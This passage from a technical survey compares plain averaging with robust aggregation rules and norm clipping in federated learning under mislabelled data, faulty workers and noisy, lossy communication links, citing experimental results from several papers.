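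Overhead rises further when the server must not see individual updates. *PRoVeFL* (2026) describes a protocol, tested with 10 to 200 clients, in which several servers aggregate updates privately and can prove that they did so correctly. In this protocol, the overhead of both the trimmed mean and Krum grows with the square of the number of clients. The overhead of a simpler check on the length of each update grows only linearly, and for a model of 100,000 parameters its communication stayed at 0.005 gigabytes regardless of the number of clients. Centred clipping also depends only on lengths, measured from a known centre, and Karimireddy's group describes a single pass of it as compatible with secure aggregation.

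## The view that accidental faults are limited and averaging can be enough

A robust rule has to handle any vector a worker could send, but many broken workers can send only a narrow range of vectors. If a phone's owner has tagged cats as dogs, the phone still runs the right program on real pictures, so its update has an ordinary length but points in a partly wrong direction. A server that guards against this phone as if it might send 10³⁸ uses more protection than it needs, and it loses accuracy when honest workers differ. *FedRDF* (2024) describes a system that avoids this loss in ordinary rounds by averaging, and uses a robust rule only when it detects malicious clients.

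Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, go further and defend averaging even when some workers are faulty. They are concerned with attackers, such as users who report spam as legitimate mail to spoil a filter, but their mathematics does not depend on motive. They define a poisoned worker as one that follows the protocol but has some or all of its labels wrong, and this definition also covers a careless annotator.

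### Why a wrong label does limited damage

Their main example is softmax regression, a simple classifier. The model has one block of parameters $w_c$ for each class $c$. For an input with features $x$, such as the pixels of an image, it computes a score $w_c^\top x$ for every class and converts the scores into probabilities $p_c$ that add up to one. The loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the label. The gradient for block $c$ is

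$$(p_c - \mathbf{1}[y=c])\,x$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y=c]$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The label affects nothing else in the formula.

Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first class is correct. The factors multiplying $x$ are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the gradient is 0.37 times as long as $x$. If the image is mislabelled as the third class, the factors are 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9, and the gradient is 1.16 times as long as $x$. This gradient is about three times as long as the correct one and points the wrong way, but the damage is limited because changing a label always adds $x$ to one block of the gradient and subtracts it from another. That moves the gradient by $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert x\rVert$, whatever the model's parameters are. Peng and colleagues prove that no label can make the gradient longer than $2\lVert x\rVert$.

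They describe the workers with two quantities. Heterogeneity $\xi$ limits how far any honest worker's gradient lies from the honest average, and disturbance $A$ does the same for the faulty workers:

$$\max_{k\ \text{honest}} \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_k(w) - \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(w)\rVert \le \xi, \qquad \max_{k\ \text{faulty}} \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_k(w) - \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(w)\rVert \le A$$

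Here $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the loss on worker $k$'s data, including any wrong labels, and both limits must hold for every $w$. The whole argument depends on $A$ being finite, which it is not for a Byzantine worker.

The size of $A$ relative to $\xi$ matters as much as the size of either. If every honest worker holds a single class that no other honest worker has, honest gradients differ about as much as mislabelled ones do, and Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is then at most of the same order as $\xi$. With nine honest workers, ten classes and images of similar brightness, their formulas still allow $A$ to be up to about eight times $\xi$, but the two were close in their experiments when the data were this uneven. For neural networks, they measured $A$ and found it bounded, but did not prove that it always is.

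### What the average and the robust rules lose

Let $\delta = f/n$ be the share of faulty workers. The average of all gradients is $1-\delta$ times the honest average plus $\delta$ times the faulty average, so its distance from the honest average is at most $\delta A$. In the earlier example with the drifting sensor, the honest average is 1.05 and one worker in five is faulty and sends 0.6. The disturbance is 0.45, so the average is off by 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. For the sensor stuck at 100, the disturbance is 98.95 and the average is off by 19.79.

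For a robust rule, Peng and colleagues use a coefficient $\rho$. The rule's output may lie at most $\rho$ times as far from the honest average as the most distant honest update does. This resembles the $(f,\kappa)$ definition, with the largest honest deviation in place of the variance. When training runs long enough, the following errors remain, measured as the squared length of the honest workers' gradient and given up to constant factors:

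$$\text{average: } \delta^2A^2 \qquad \text{robust rule: } \rho^2\xi^2 \qquad \text{lower limit for any rule: } \delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$$

The average and the robust rule have the same constant. These results assume worker momentum. With ordinary stochastic gradients, sampling noise adds an error of $\delta^2\sigma^2$ for the average and $\rho^2\sigma^2$ for a robust rule.

The lower limit comes from the same ambiguity as the bound on $\kappa$. The workers with the rarer label may be mislabelled or honest, and the server receives the same gradients either way. When $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, the average is within a constant factor of this limit, so no other rule can improve on it by more than that factor.

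If $A$ is of the order of $\xi$, the formulas give the following errors in units of $\xi^2$. FABA repeatedly deletes the update farthest from the current average until it has removed $f$ updates, then averages the rest.

| Rule | Formula | $\delta=0.1$ | $\delta=0.3$ | $\delta=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $\delta^2$ | 0.010 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 | 4 |
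| FABA | $\delta^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9 | no guarantee |
| Centred clipping | $\delta$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With one faulty worker in ten, the average and the trimmed mean are practically equal. The gap is much larger at 40%, but the trimmed mean's 4 is an upper bound and probably too pessimistic. For a model with one parameter, every value that survives the trimming lies between two honest values, so the trimmed mean can't be farther from the honest average than the most distant honest worker. This lowers the bound to 1, which is still about six times the average's 0.16.

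The table also depends heavily on $A$ being close to $\xi$. Ignoring constants, the average has a smaller error than the trimmed mean only if $A < \xi/(1-2\delta)$. With 10% faulty workers, this means the mislabelled workers must deviate less than 1.25 times as far as the most unusual honest one. With one faulty worker in five, the limit is 1.67 times. The drifting sensor exceeds it, since its disturbance of 0.45 is three times the honest workers' 0.15, and the trimmed mean has a smaller error (0.05) than the average (0.09). If all honest workers have the same data, $\xi$ is zero and only the average has a lasting error.

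The average's guarantee holds for any faulty fraction $\delta$ below one, whereas a robust rule has no guarantee once half of the workers are faulty. If an app release mislabels a few categories on 60% of phones, no robust rule has a guarantee, but the average's error is still at most of the order of $0.36A^2$, which is tolerable if $A$ is small.

### Ten workers, one of them mislabelled

Peng and colleagues tested this with ten workers, one of which had wrong labels. They trained softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They divided the data in three ways: at random, so that all workers had similar data; mildly unevenly; and with each class on a single worker. The faulty worker either changed every label $b$ to $9-b$ or picked the label that the current model considered least likely. A bug in a label table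 could cause the first error, but no accident would produce the second, because it requires someone to watch the model.

When each class's examples were all on a single worker, the average was the most accurate rule in all three tasks, and the trimmed mean failed on both neural networks. No rule matched the accuracy of training without faults, which was unavoidable because the faulty worker held the only examples of one class. With two or three faulty workers, the average still generally did best on this split.

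In softmax regression with randomly divided data, all the robust rules came close to the accuracy of fault-free training, and the average was visibly worse. This goes against the paper's thesis but agrees with the theory, because $\xi$ is small when workers have similar data. On the mildly uneven split, FABA and LFighter did best in softmax regression. LFighter is a defence that clusters the gradients and discards the cluster that looks mislabelled. In the neural networks, the average was mostly about as accurate as the best rules on both splits.

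A larger experiment with the small neural network varied how uneven the data was and what share of the faulty worker's labels were wrong. The table shows some of the results as percent accuracy.

| Data across workers | Wrong labels | Average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | all | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Uneven | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
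| Uneven | 40% | 94.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 89.4 |
| Uneven | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| Extremely uneven | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| Extremely uneven | 40% | 94.2 | 91.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 78.6 |
| Extremely uneven | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

The average was the most accurate rule in 21 of the 36 combinations. With no wrong labels, it was the most accurate at every level of unevenness, and on extremely uneven data it was more than 14 points more accurate than the trimmed mean. When at most 60% of the faulty worker's labels were wrong, the average stayed within 0.4 points of the best rule. It fell far behind only when all of that worker's labels were wrong and the data were uneven but not extremely so, where LFighter was up to 11 points more accurate.

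This pattern is fairly favourable for accidental faults. Tired annotators get some labels wrong, and averaging works despite those errors. A bug that swaps the label codes makes every label wrong, and the better choice then depends on how different the honest workers are. Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when the data are sufficiently heterogeneous or when $A$ is comparable to $\xi$. A server can't easily follow this advice, since it would have to know which workers are faulty to measure either quantity.

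The case for averaging gets stronger when there is no server. In peer-to-peer training, each worker combines its model with those of its neighbours, and a worker with few neighbours may have a high share of faulty ones even if faults are rare overall. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that the error of a suitably weighted average remains of order $\delta^2A^2$ whatever the network's structure, while the error of the robust rules depends on the worst neighbourhood. In one of their test networks, one worker in ten had mislabelled data, but its model made up a third of those that some honest workers combined. When data differed greatly between workers, the average was the most accurate rule in that network, and the trimmed mean and FABA lost much of their accuracy. Robust rules again did better when the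 workers' data was similar.

### Averaging when faulty workers are very rare

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) defend averaging by arguing that hardly any workers in large commercial systems are hostile, rather than by assuming that a wrong update is small. Earlier papers had tested attacks in which 20% to 50% of workers were compromised. For an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy the phones or break into them, then keep the malicious code working through every new version of the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of workers a realistic maximum for attackers who can only alter data, and 0.01% for those who control the model update itself.

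Within these limits, averaging held up fairly well. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of workers had poisoned data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% sent arbitrary updates. On a dataset of shopping records, it fell from 85.4% to 85.3% with poisoned data and to 76.4% with arbitrary updates. The paper gives inconsistent figures for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Arbitrary updates lowered accuracy by 10 points according to its introduction, but by about 2 according to its main results. In training among up to a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, poisoned data had no effect even with plain averaging.

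Sampling explains the results with large numbers of phones. In the FEMNIST experiment, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are compromised, about three in all, the server should pick one roughly every 200 rounds, or two or three times in 500 rounds. That client can send an update multiplied by 10²⁰, which Shejwalkar and colleagues confirm stops all further learning. They report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so damage late in training does not affect the figure. An operator would get the same benefit only by saving earlier versions of the model and going back to the best one.

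This largely reconciles their result with the older claim, repeated in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), that a single malicious client can compromise averaging. One malicious client can do so once the server selects it, but when such clients are so few, the model may already be good by then.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, also question the assumption that malicious clients are rare. They accept it for apps such as Gboard and Siri, which have protection against fake accounts. On less secure platforms, an attacker can use free phone emulators to run many fake clients on one machine, and these may make up more than 10% of all clients. Houmansadr also co-wrote the earlier paper with Shejwalkar. *BadSampler* (2024) presents a newer attack designed to work within the production limits that Shejwalkar's group proposed.

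The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are based on the cost of an attack, so they have little bearing on accidental faults. Nobody has to pay for a sensor to fail or a software release to be bad, and contracts between hospitals do not prevent a processor from miscalculating. The sampling argument applies to accidental faults only if they are as rare as those limits.

### Accidents without a limit

The argument from bounded disturbance covers wrong labels in classification. Several ordinary accidents are outside it.

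Wrong units can make an accidental fault large. The limit on the gradient is $2\lVert x\rVert$, so it grows with the features. If one worker's software stores pixel values from 0 to 255 while the others use 0 to 1, its limit is 255 times higher. If the disturbance rises from $\xi$ to $255\xi$, one such worker in ten would give the average an error of about $650\xi^2$, compared with $0.016\xi^2$ for the trimmed mean. A wrong label can have the same effect if the model predicts a quantity instead of a class. With a squared-error loss, the gradient is proportional to the difference between the prediction and the label, and entering a distance in millimetres instead of metres makes the label a thousand times too large.

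A misconfigured learning rate can do even more damage, because in federated averaging a worker takes several steps before it reports. Near the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $\mu$, each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\mu$. With $\eta\mu = 0.5$, the distance halves at every step. If someone sets $\eta$ ten times too high, the factor becomes −4, and after ten steps a worker whose data and labels are all correct is about a million times farther from the minimum than when it started.

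Some flipped bits cause limited errors, while others cause errors too large for averaging to dilute. A 32-bit floating-point number has 23 bits for its digits, and flipping any one of them changes the number by at most half its size. Flipping the sign bit changes it by twice its size. Flipping one of the eight exponent bits can change it by far more. If one worker sends the 1.7 × 10³⁸ from the earlier example, that value adds 1.7 × 10³⁵ to an average over a thousand workers.

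### Clipping long updates

A server can impose the missing limit itself by norm clipping, which Shejwalkar and colleagues call norm-bounding. The server shortens every update longer than a threshold $\tau$ to exactly $\tau$ and then averages. This is centred clipping with the centre fixed at zero. If the honest updates are all shorter than $\tau$, a faulty worker's clipped update is at most $2\tau$ from their average, whether the cause is a wrong unit, a flipped bit or an attack. The average of all the clipped updates is then off by at most $2\delta\tau$.

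With $\tau = 1.2$ in the example of the five workers, the stuck sensor's 100 becomes 1.2 and the average is 1.08, close to the correct 1.05. The attacker's −9.2, which would have made the model move backwards, becomes −1.2, and the average is 0.6. The model still moves in the right direction, though more slowly. The drifting sensor's 0.6 is below the threshold and stays unchanged, so the average is still 0.96.

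Norm clipping takes little computation and loses little accuracy. In the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack, it reached 86.6% accuracy, the same as plain averaging, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum 46.9%. With up to 1% of workers compromised, attacks lowered its accuracy by less than one point in most settings, about the same as with MultiKrum and the trimmed mean. On FEMNIST with 10% compromised, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm clipping. But in a very long run of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of workers sending hostile updates, clipping lost up to 5 points, while MultiKrum and the trimmed mean lost nothing.

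That loss fits how clipping works, since clipping limits the length of a wrong update but doesn't change its direction. A consistent error that stays below the threshold gets through in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping the number of examples any one worker may contribute is another simple way to limit the effect of mislabelled data. More mislabelled examples produce a longer update, so the cap reduces the error before it reaches the server.

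If the threshold $\tau$ is too low, the server also shortens the updates of honest workers with unusual data, and the model learns less from them. A threshold that suits the first rounds may be far too high later, because honest updates usually shrink as training progresses. Once the four honest workers in the example send values around 0.01, a stuck sensor's value clipped to 1.2 still adds 0.24 to the average, thirty times their combined contribution. Tying $\tau$ to the median length of the current updates would avoid this as long as most workers are sound. Clipping also cannot fix an update containing "not a number", a special value that an overflow can produce, because such an update has no length to shorten. Any sum that includes this value also becomes "not a number", so the server has to discard such updates first.

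## The view that link noise should be handled as noise

Clipping and the robust rules are both based on the assumption that most updates reach the server intact. Over a noisy radio link, none do, because receiver noise shifts every number in every update. If every noisy worker counts as faulty, $f$ equals $n$ and no robust rule has a guarantee. The guarantees hold if the workers all count as honest, but they depend on the variance of the honest updates, which now includes the noise.

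Wireless engineers mostly describe link noise by its statistics and design the transmission and the training around them. They argue that the errors cancel when updates are averaged, because receiver noise has a mean of zero and is independent across workers' links. Discarding the most extreme updates loses data without removing the noise, because the remaining updates are noisy too.

### What each rule leaves of the noise

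Suppose $n$ workers send the same value for a parameter, and each link adds independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The average of the received values has variance σ²/$n$, because the $n$ variances add up to $n$σ² and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$.

For the median, about half of the received values should lie below the true one. By chance, the actual share typically differs from one half by $1/(2\sqrt n)$. This moves the median by that amount divided by the density of the noise at its centre, which is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$ for normally distributed noise. With many workers, the variance is therefore

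$$\left(\frac{1/(2\sqrt n)}{1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})}\right)^2 = \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \approx 1.57\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Krum returns a single update with all its noise. In a model with many parameters, the noise vectors on all the links have nearly the same length, so Krum cannot pick an especially clean update. The noise variance in the update it returns is about σ² per parameter.

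| Rule | Variance left, normal noise | With 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | σ²/$n$ | 0.010σ² |
| Geometric median, many parameters | about σ²/$n$ | 0.010σ² |
| Trimmed mean, 10% cut at each end | about 1.06σ²/$n$ | 0.011σ² |
| MultiKrum, $m=90$ | about σ²/$m$ | 0.011σ² |
| Coordinate-wise median | about 1.57σ²/$n$ | 0.016σ² |
| Krum | about σ² | σ² |

When the noise is normal, no unbiased rule is more accurate than the average. The coordinate-wise median needs 157 workers to match an average over 100, and adding workers does not make Krum more accurate. But the trimmed mean, MultiKrum and the geometric median are almost as accurate as the average. Noise is therefore a strong argument against rules like Krum that pick a single update, but only a weak one against mild trimming.

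Some systems use the radio channel to add the updates together. *Convergence of Federated Learning over a Noisy Downlink* (Mohammadi Amiri, Gündüz and colleagues, 2020) uses an upload scheme in which all devices transmit at once, as analogue signals whose strength represents the parameter values. The signals add up in the air, and the receiver adds its noise once to the sum instead of once per device. If all the signals arrive equally strong, dividing by $n$ leaves a noise variance of only σ²/$n^2$. The server receives only the sum, so it cannot take the median of the individual updates.

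### How much noise training can absorb

Averaging reduces the noise in one round, but training lasts for hundreds of rounds, and the model also has to travel back to the workers. Wei and Shen (2021), in *Federated Learning over Noisy Channels*, worked out how clean the two links have to be. In round $t$, the server broadcasts the model $w_t$ and each worker $k$ receives its own noisy copy. The worker trains from that copy and uploads a vector $x_t^k$, which also picks up noise:

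$$\hat w_t^k = w_t + a_t^k, \qquad \hat x_t^k = x_t^k + b_t^k$$

The noise vectors $a$ and $b$ have mean zero and bounded variance, and their distribution does not otherwise matter. The worker can upload either its whole model or only the change since the copy it received, and the two are equivalent when there is no noise.

Stochastic gradient descent tolerates some added noise because its random batches already make the gradients noisy. If the link adds errors with a tenth of the batch noise's variance, the total variance rises by 10%, as if each gradient were computed on 91 examples instead of 100. Wei and Shen call this principle "flying under the radar".

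The threshold falls as training progresses. In Wei and Shen's analysis, the learning rate shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, so the variance that random batches add to the model shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, and link noise of constant strength eventually exceeds it. They prove that federated averaging keeps its usual rate of convergence, with a squared error of order $1/T$ after $T$ rounds, if the signal-to-noise ratio grows as $t^2$, which means a hundredfold increase between rounds 10 and 100. The noise still enlarges the constant in front of $1/T$ by an amount proportional to the number of parameters.

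If workers upload only the changes to their parameters, the signal-to-noise ratio of the upload can stay constant. For example, suppose typical parameters have size 1 and the signal has ten times the power of the noise (10 decibels). If a worker sends its whole model, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Late in training, when a worker changes its parameters by about 0.01, this noise is about thirty times larger than the change. A worker that sends only the change can amplify it to full transmission power. After the server scales it back down, the noise is about 0.003, a third of the change, and it keeps shrinking as the changes do.

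When the server samples different workers in each round, the ratio on the download still has to grow as $t^2$. A newly selected worker has no earlier model to add a change to, so it needs the whole model.

This growth need not use extra energy, since the server can use less power early and more later. Over 500 rounds with a fixed energy budget, the last round gets three times the average power and the first gets less than one eighty-thousandth of the average. Wei and Shen tested this schedule on CIFAR-10 with 100 workers, ten of which took part in each round. The table gives test accuracy in percent. For workers that upload changes, only the download power grows.

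| Workers upload | Data across workers | No noise | Equal power | Growing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole models | similar | 79.5 | 71.7 | 78.9 |
| Whole models | uneven | 54.3 | 44.3 | 52.1 |
| Changes | similar | 79.5 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Changes | uneven | 54.3 | 47.7 | 53.2 |

With growing power, noise lowered accuracy by at most about two points, compared with six to ten with equal power. In a run with uneven data and all workers taking part, accuracy under equal power declined during the last 150 rounds. Sending changes did not always help by itself. On handwritten digits with equal power, accuracy was 96.7% with changes and 98.5% with whole models. Where the transmitter's power is fixed, the receiver can instead average several copies of the same message. Raising the number of copies in steps from 1 to 25 brought CIFAR-10 accuracy to 75.6% with similar data.

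The theorem shows that growth as $t^2$ is sufficient, not that it is necessary, and it covers only strongly convex losses. Slower schedules did much worse in Wei and Shen's experiments. But Upadhyay and Hashemi (2023), in *Improved Convergence Analysis and SNR Control Strategies for Federated Learning*, derived milder requirements for smooth losses of any shape, including those of many neural networks. For gradient descent with a fixed learning rate $\eta$, they bound the average squared gradient by

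$$\frac{2\,(f(w_0)-f^*)}{T\eta} + \eta L\delta^2 + L^2\,\overline{N^2} + \eta L\,\overline{U^2}$$

where $f(w_0)-f^*$ is how far the starting loss lies above the minimum, $L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, and $\delta^2$ is the variance from random batches. $\overline{N^2}$ and $\overline{U^2}$ are the average noise power on the download and the upload. A small learning rate shrinks the upload term but not the download term, because a worker that receives a wrong model computes its gradient in the wrong place. Upload noise therefore slows training down, while download noise can stop it from converging.

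By this analysis, the ratio needs to grow only as $\sqrt t$ on the upload and as $t$ on the download. Over the first hundred rounds, it grows by factors of 10 and 100, compared with 10,000 under a $t^2$ schedule. The advantage for uploads depends on the noise entering before the server multiplies by the learning rate. If workers multiply first, as in federated averaging, they have to amplify their small updates before sending them to get the same benefit.

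Changing the algorithm can also reduce the noise. In *Noise-Robust and Resource-Efficient ADMM-based Federated Learning*, Lari, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) started from a method in which each worker needs twice the current model minus the previous one. If the worker computes this from two downloads, each with noise variance ζ², the result has noise variance 4ζ² + ζ² = 5ζ². Their server computes this combination before sending it, so the worker receives one vector with noise variance ζ². They proved convergence for linear regression with noise on both the uplink and the downlink.

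### Flipped bits

Additive noise is the natural model for analogue transmission. Most networks are digital, so the receiver decides whether each bit is a 0 or a 1, and noise causes it to get some bits wrong.

Ordinary networks remove nearly all of these errors before they reach the server. The sender adds redundant bits that let the receiver correct a limited number of errors. It also adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. If the receiver computes a different checksum, it rejects the packet and requests it again, so noise on such a link uses extra time and energy but doesn't reduce accuracy. A 32-bit checksum misses about one in four billion random corruptions.

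Error correction and retransmission take air time, which can matter for a battery-powered sensor. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Wireless Communication for Lossy Gradient Updates in IoT Federated Learning*, simulated uploads without either and reached similar learning results in half the air time. *Approximate Wireless Communication for Federated Learning* (2023) had already reported saving at least half the time. It also found that random bit errors can seriously harm training unless the receiver limits the values they produce.

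How much harm a flipped bit does depends on how the sender writes numbers. In a fixed-point format, the bits divide a range of width $R$ into ever finer steps: the first bit is worth $R/2$, the second $R/4$, and so on. If each bit flips independently with a small probability $p$, the expected squared error is about

$$p\left(\frac{R^2}{4} + \frac{R^2}{16} + \frac{R^2}{64} + \dots\right) = \frac{pR^2}{3}$$

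At an error rate of one bit in ten, a single number is typically off by 18% of the range, while an average over five workers is off by about 8%.

Qu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Federated Learning to Communication Error?*, used this error term to compare the two links. They derived one bound on training error for a noisy upload and another for a noisy download, and set the two equal:

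$$p_{\text{down}} = \frac{p_{\text{up}}}{2n}\left(\frac{R_{\text{update}}}{R_{\text{model}}}\right)^2$$

The formula includes the number of workers $n$ because the server averages the upload errors, and it includes the ranges because a flipped bit does more damage to numbers that cover a wider range. The experiment with handwritten digits used five workers, and the model's parameters covered a range about ten times as wide as the updates did. The formula gives $2 \times 5 \times 10^2 = 1{,}000$, so the upload should tolerate a thousand times as many errors.

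The measurements agreed with the formula. Training tolerated an error rate of $10^{-1}$ on the upload but only $10^{-4}$ on the download, and the results were the same for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. When the workers uploaded whole models, the two ranges were about equal, and the formula predicted that the tolerances would differ by a factor of 10. The measured tolerances were $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$. The higher upload tolerance is another reason to send changes, besides the one Wei and Shen found for analogue links.

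The reported tolerances are powers of ten, so their exact agreement could hide smaller differences. The tasks were also easy, and all workers had similar data. In the model, every worker receives the same corrupted copy of the download. Phones in different places usually make different errors, which would partly cancel when the server averages their updates, so the real gap between the links may be smaller.

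Bit errors also do not have exactly zero mean, although the proof assumes they do. Flipping a 1 lowers a fixed-point number and flipping a 0 raises it, so large values tend to fall and small ones tend to rise. If each bit flips with probability $p$, a number $w$ arrives on average as $(1-2p)w + 2pc$, where $c$ is the middle of the range. When the range is centred on zero and $p = 0.1$, every update shrinks by 20% on average. Averaging over more workers does not correct this, but the shrinkage only acts like a lower learning rate.

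None of this carries over to 32-bit floating-point numbers, because of their exponent bits. At an error rate of $10^{-4}$, a model with a million parameters would arrive with about a hundred flips in the highest exponent bit alone. There are several ways to prevent this:

- The sender can leave the dangerous bits out. The method in *Free Privacy Protection for Wireless Federated Learning* (2025) converts parameters to fixed point and transmits only the fraction bits, so channel noise cannot flip a sign or an exponent.
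- The receiver can overwrite bits that must be wrong. Gradients mostly lie between −1 and 1, as Ma and colleagues point out, and every floating-point number in that interval has 0 as its highest exponent bit. They mask the received bits to keep values within such limits.
- The transmitter can protect the important bits better than the rest. Radio systems often send several bits as one signal, and the most likely error is to confuse a signal with its neighbour. In a Gray code, neighbouring signals differ in one bit only, and some bit positions are less exposed to such confusions than others. Ma's group found that putting the most significant bits there notably improved learning.

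### Lost packets

Data centre links lose packets more often than they corrupt them. Large models train on thousands of accelerators (specialised chips), which exchange gradients at every step. Standard networks resend each lost packet while the other accelerators wait. If each of a thousand accelerators has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a delay at each step, at least one is late in 63% of steps.

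Warraich, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagining RDMA Through the Lens of ML*, simulated 128 machines on a network that did not wait for late data. Each step ended after a time limit and continued with the data that had arrived. Less than 1% of the data was lost, and the slowest 1% of steps became up to 2.3 times faster. *OptiNIC* (Warraich, Imran and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a network-card design. In tests, the accuracy of several language models stayed stable when up to 5% of the data was lost, and training on public cloud machines reached its target accuracy twice as fast.

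Random losses do little harm if the receiver averages only the values that arrive. Suppose that four workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and one packet is lost. The average of the other three is 1.1, 1.07, 1.03 or 1.0, depending on which is missing. The mean of these four results is 1.05, the correct average, so the loss adds noise but no bias. Weintraub, Banner and Orda (2025), in *Distributed Training under Packet Loss*, use this rule for gradients.

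They also have to deal with losses in the other direction. In their system each worker looks after one part of the model, updates it and broadcasts the new version. A worker that misses the broadcast keeps its old version, so the copies drift apart. Let $p$ be the probability of a loss and $s^2$ the mean squared size of one update. If two workers both receive the next broadcast, their copies agree again. If exactly one of them does, Weintraub and colleagues take the copies to differ by one update, and if neither does, the old difference remains. The expected squared difference $E_t$ then follows

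$$E_{t+1} = 2p(1-p)\,s^2 + p^2E_t \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{2p}{1+p}\,s^2$$

At 10% loss, the copies settle at a squared difference of 0.18$s^2$, however long training runs. This calculation is somewhat optimistic, because a worker that misses one broadcast may also have missed the one before and be several updates behind. If updates are independent, counting these cases gives a squared difference of $2p/(1-p^2)$ times $s^2$. At 40% loss this is 0.95$s^2$ instead of 0.57$s^2$, but it is still a fixed limit, because one successful broadcast clears a worker's whole backlog.

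They tested the method on LLaMA-2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, for 5,000 steps on 64 accelerators with simulated losses. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. On text outside the training set it rose as follows:

| Packets lost | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.65 | |
| 10% | 10.78 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 10.93 | 2.6% |
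| 30% | 11.06 | 3.8% |
| 40% | 11.36 | 6.7% |

The paper's headline figure of at most 0.8% at 10% loss matches the perplexity on the training text.

A fixed loss rate may not be the best choice, since losing gradients seems to matter more early in training than later. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *DBLP*, trained an image classifier for nine passes over the data and deleted 40% or 80% of the gradients during part of the run. Deletions in the first third left an accuracy gap that later training did not close, while deletions in the last two thirds made almost no difference.

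Their protocol, DBLP, therefore adapts its limit. It treats the start of training as critical, along with any later phase in which the gradient's length changes by half or more between checks. In critical phases it accepts losses of 0.8% to 2.4%, depending on the model, and at other times it accepts 40 percentage points more. Training with the strict limit throughout took 17% to 34% longer. The adaptive limit lowered accuracy by at most half a point on three image models and raised the perplexity of a small language model by 3%. All these tests used only three workers.

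This seems to contradict Wei and Shen, whose schedule leaves the early rounds noisy and keeps the late ones clean, but the two kinds of error behave differently. Noise of fixed strength on a whole model stays the same size as the updates shrink, while a lost packet removes a share of the gradient, so its error shrinks with the gradient. The early sensitivity is harder to reconcile with their schedule. Wei and Shen assume a loss with a single minimum, where training can recover from any early error. A neural network's loss has many minima, and early errors probably influence which one training reaches.

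Operators do not have to accept losses. *R2CC* (2025) describes a system that repairs the exchange of gradients when a network card fails partway through, with a bit-for-bit identical result. The system then redistributes traffic over the remaining cards, which changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding. In tests on a small language model, final perplexity rose by at most 0.023%. Whether to tolerate losses therefore depends mainly on how much time exact delivery takes.

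### Where the noise stops averaging out

The results so far depend on noise that is moderate in size and independent between workers. Real links often violate both conditions.

Radio signals fade as people and vehicles move and reflections interfere. Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues model this as a random gain $h$ that multiplies the signal before the receiver adds its noise. A receiver that knows $h$ can divide by it, but this turns the noise variance into σ²/|$h$|². In the standard fading model they use, the power gain |$h$|² drops below a tenth of its mean about 10% of the time, and the noise variance is then more than ten times its value at the mean gain. Very deep fades are common enough that the expected variance is infinite, so Wei and Shen's assumption of bounded variance fails. One badly faded link can dominate the average, much as a stuck sensor does, and a median would do better.

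Operators can avoid this by raising the transmission power or by leaving out workers whose signal is too weak. Leaving out the same workers every time causes a different error. A phone in a basement, for example, then contributes nothing, and the model learns less from its owner's data. Unequal packet loss has the same effect. If only the worker that sends 1.2 loses packets, and it loses half of them, the expected average in the earlier four-value example is 1.025 instead of 1.05, and more rounds do not remove this bias.

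Interference can hit many workers at once. If the errors of any two workers have correlation $r$, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,r\right)$$

With 100 workers and a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the averaged noise is 0.109σ², about eleven times the value for independent noise. It stays above 0.1σ² however many workers are added. Robust rules don't help either, because they need a majority of unaffected workers, and here there is none. The radio system has to deal with the interference, for instance by changing frequency.

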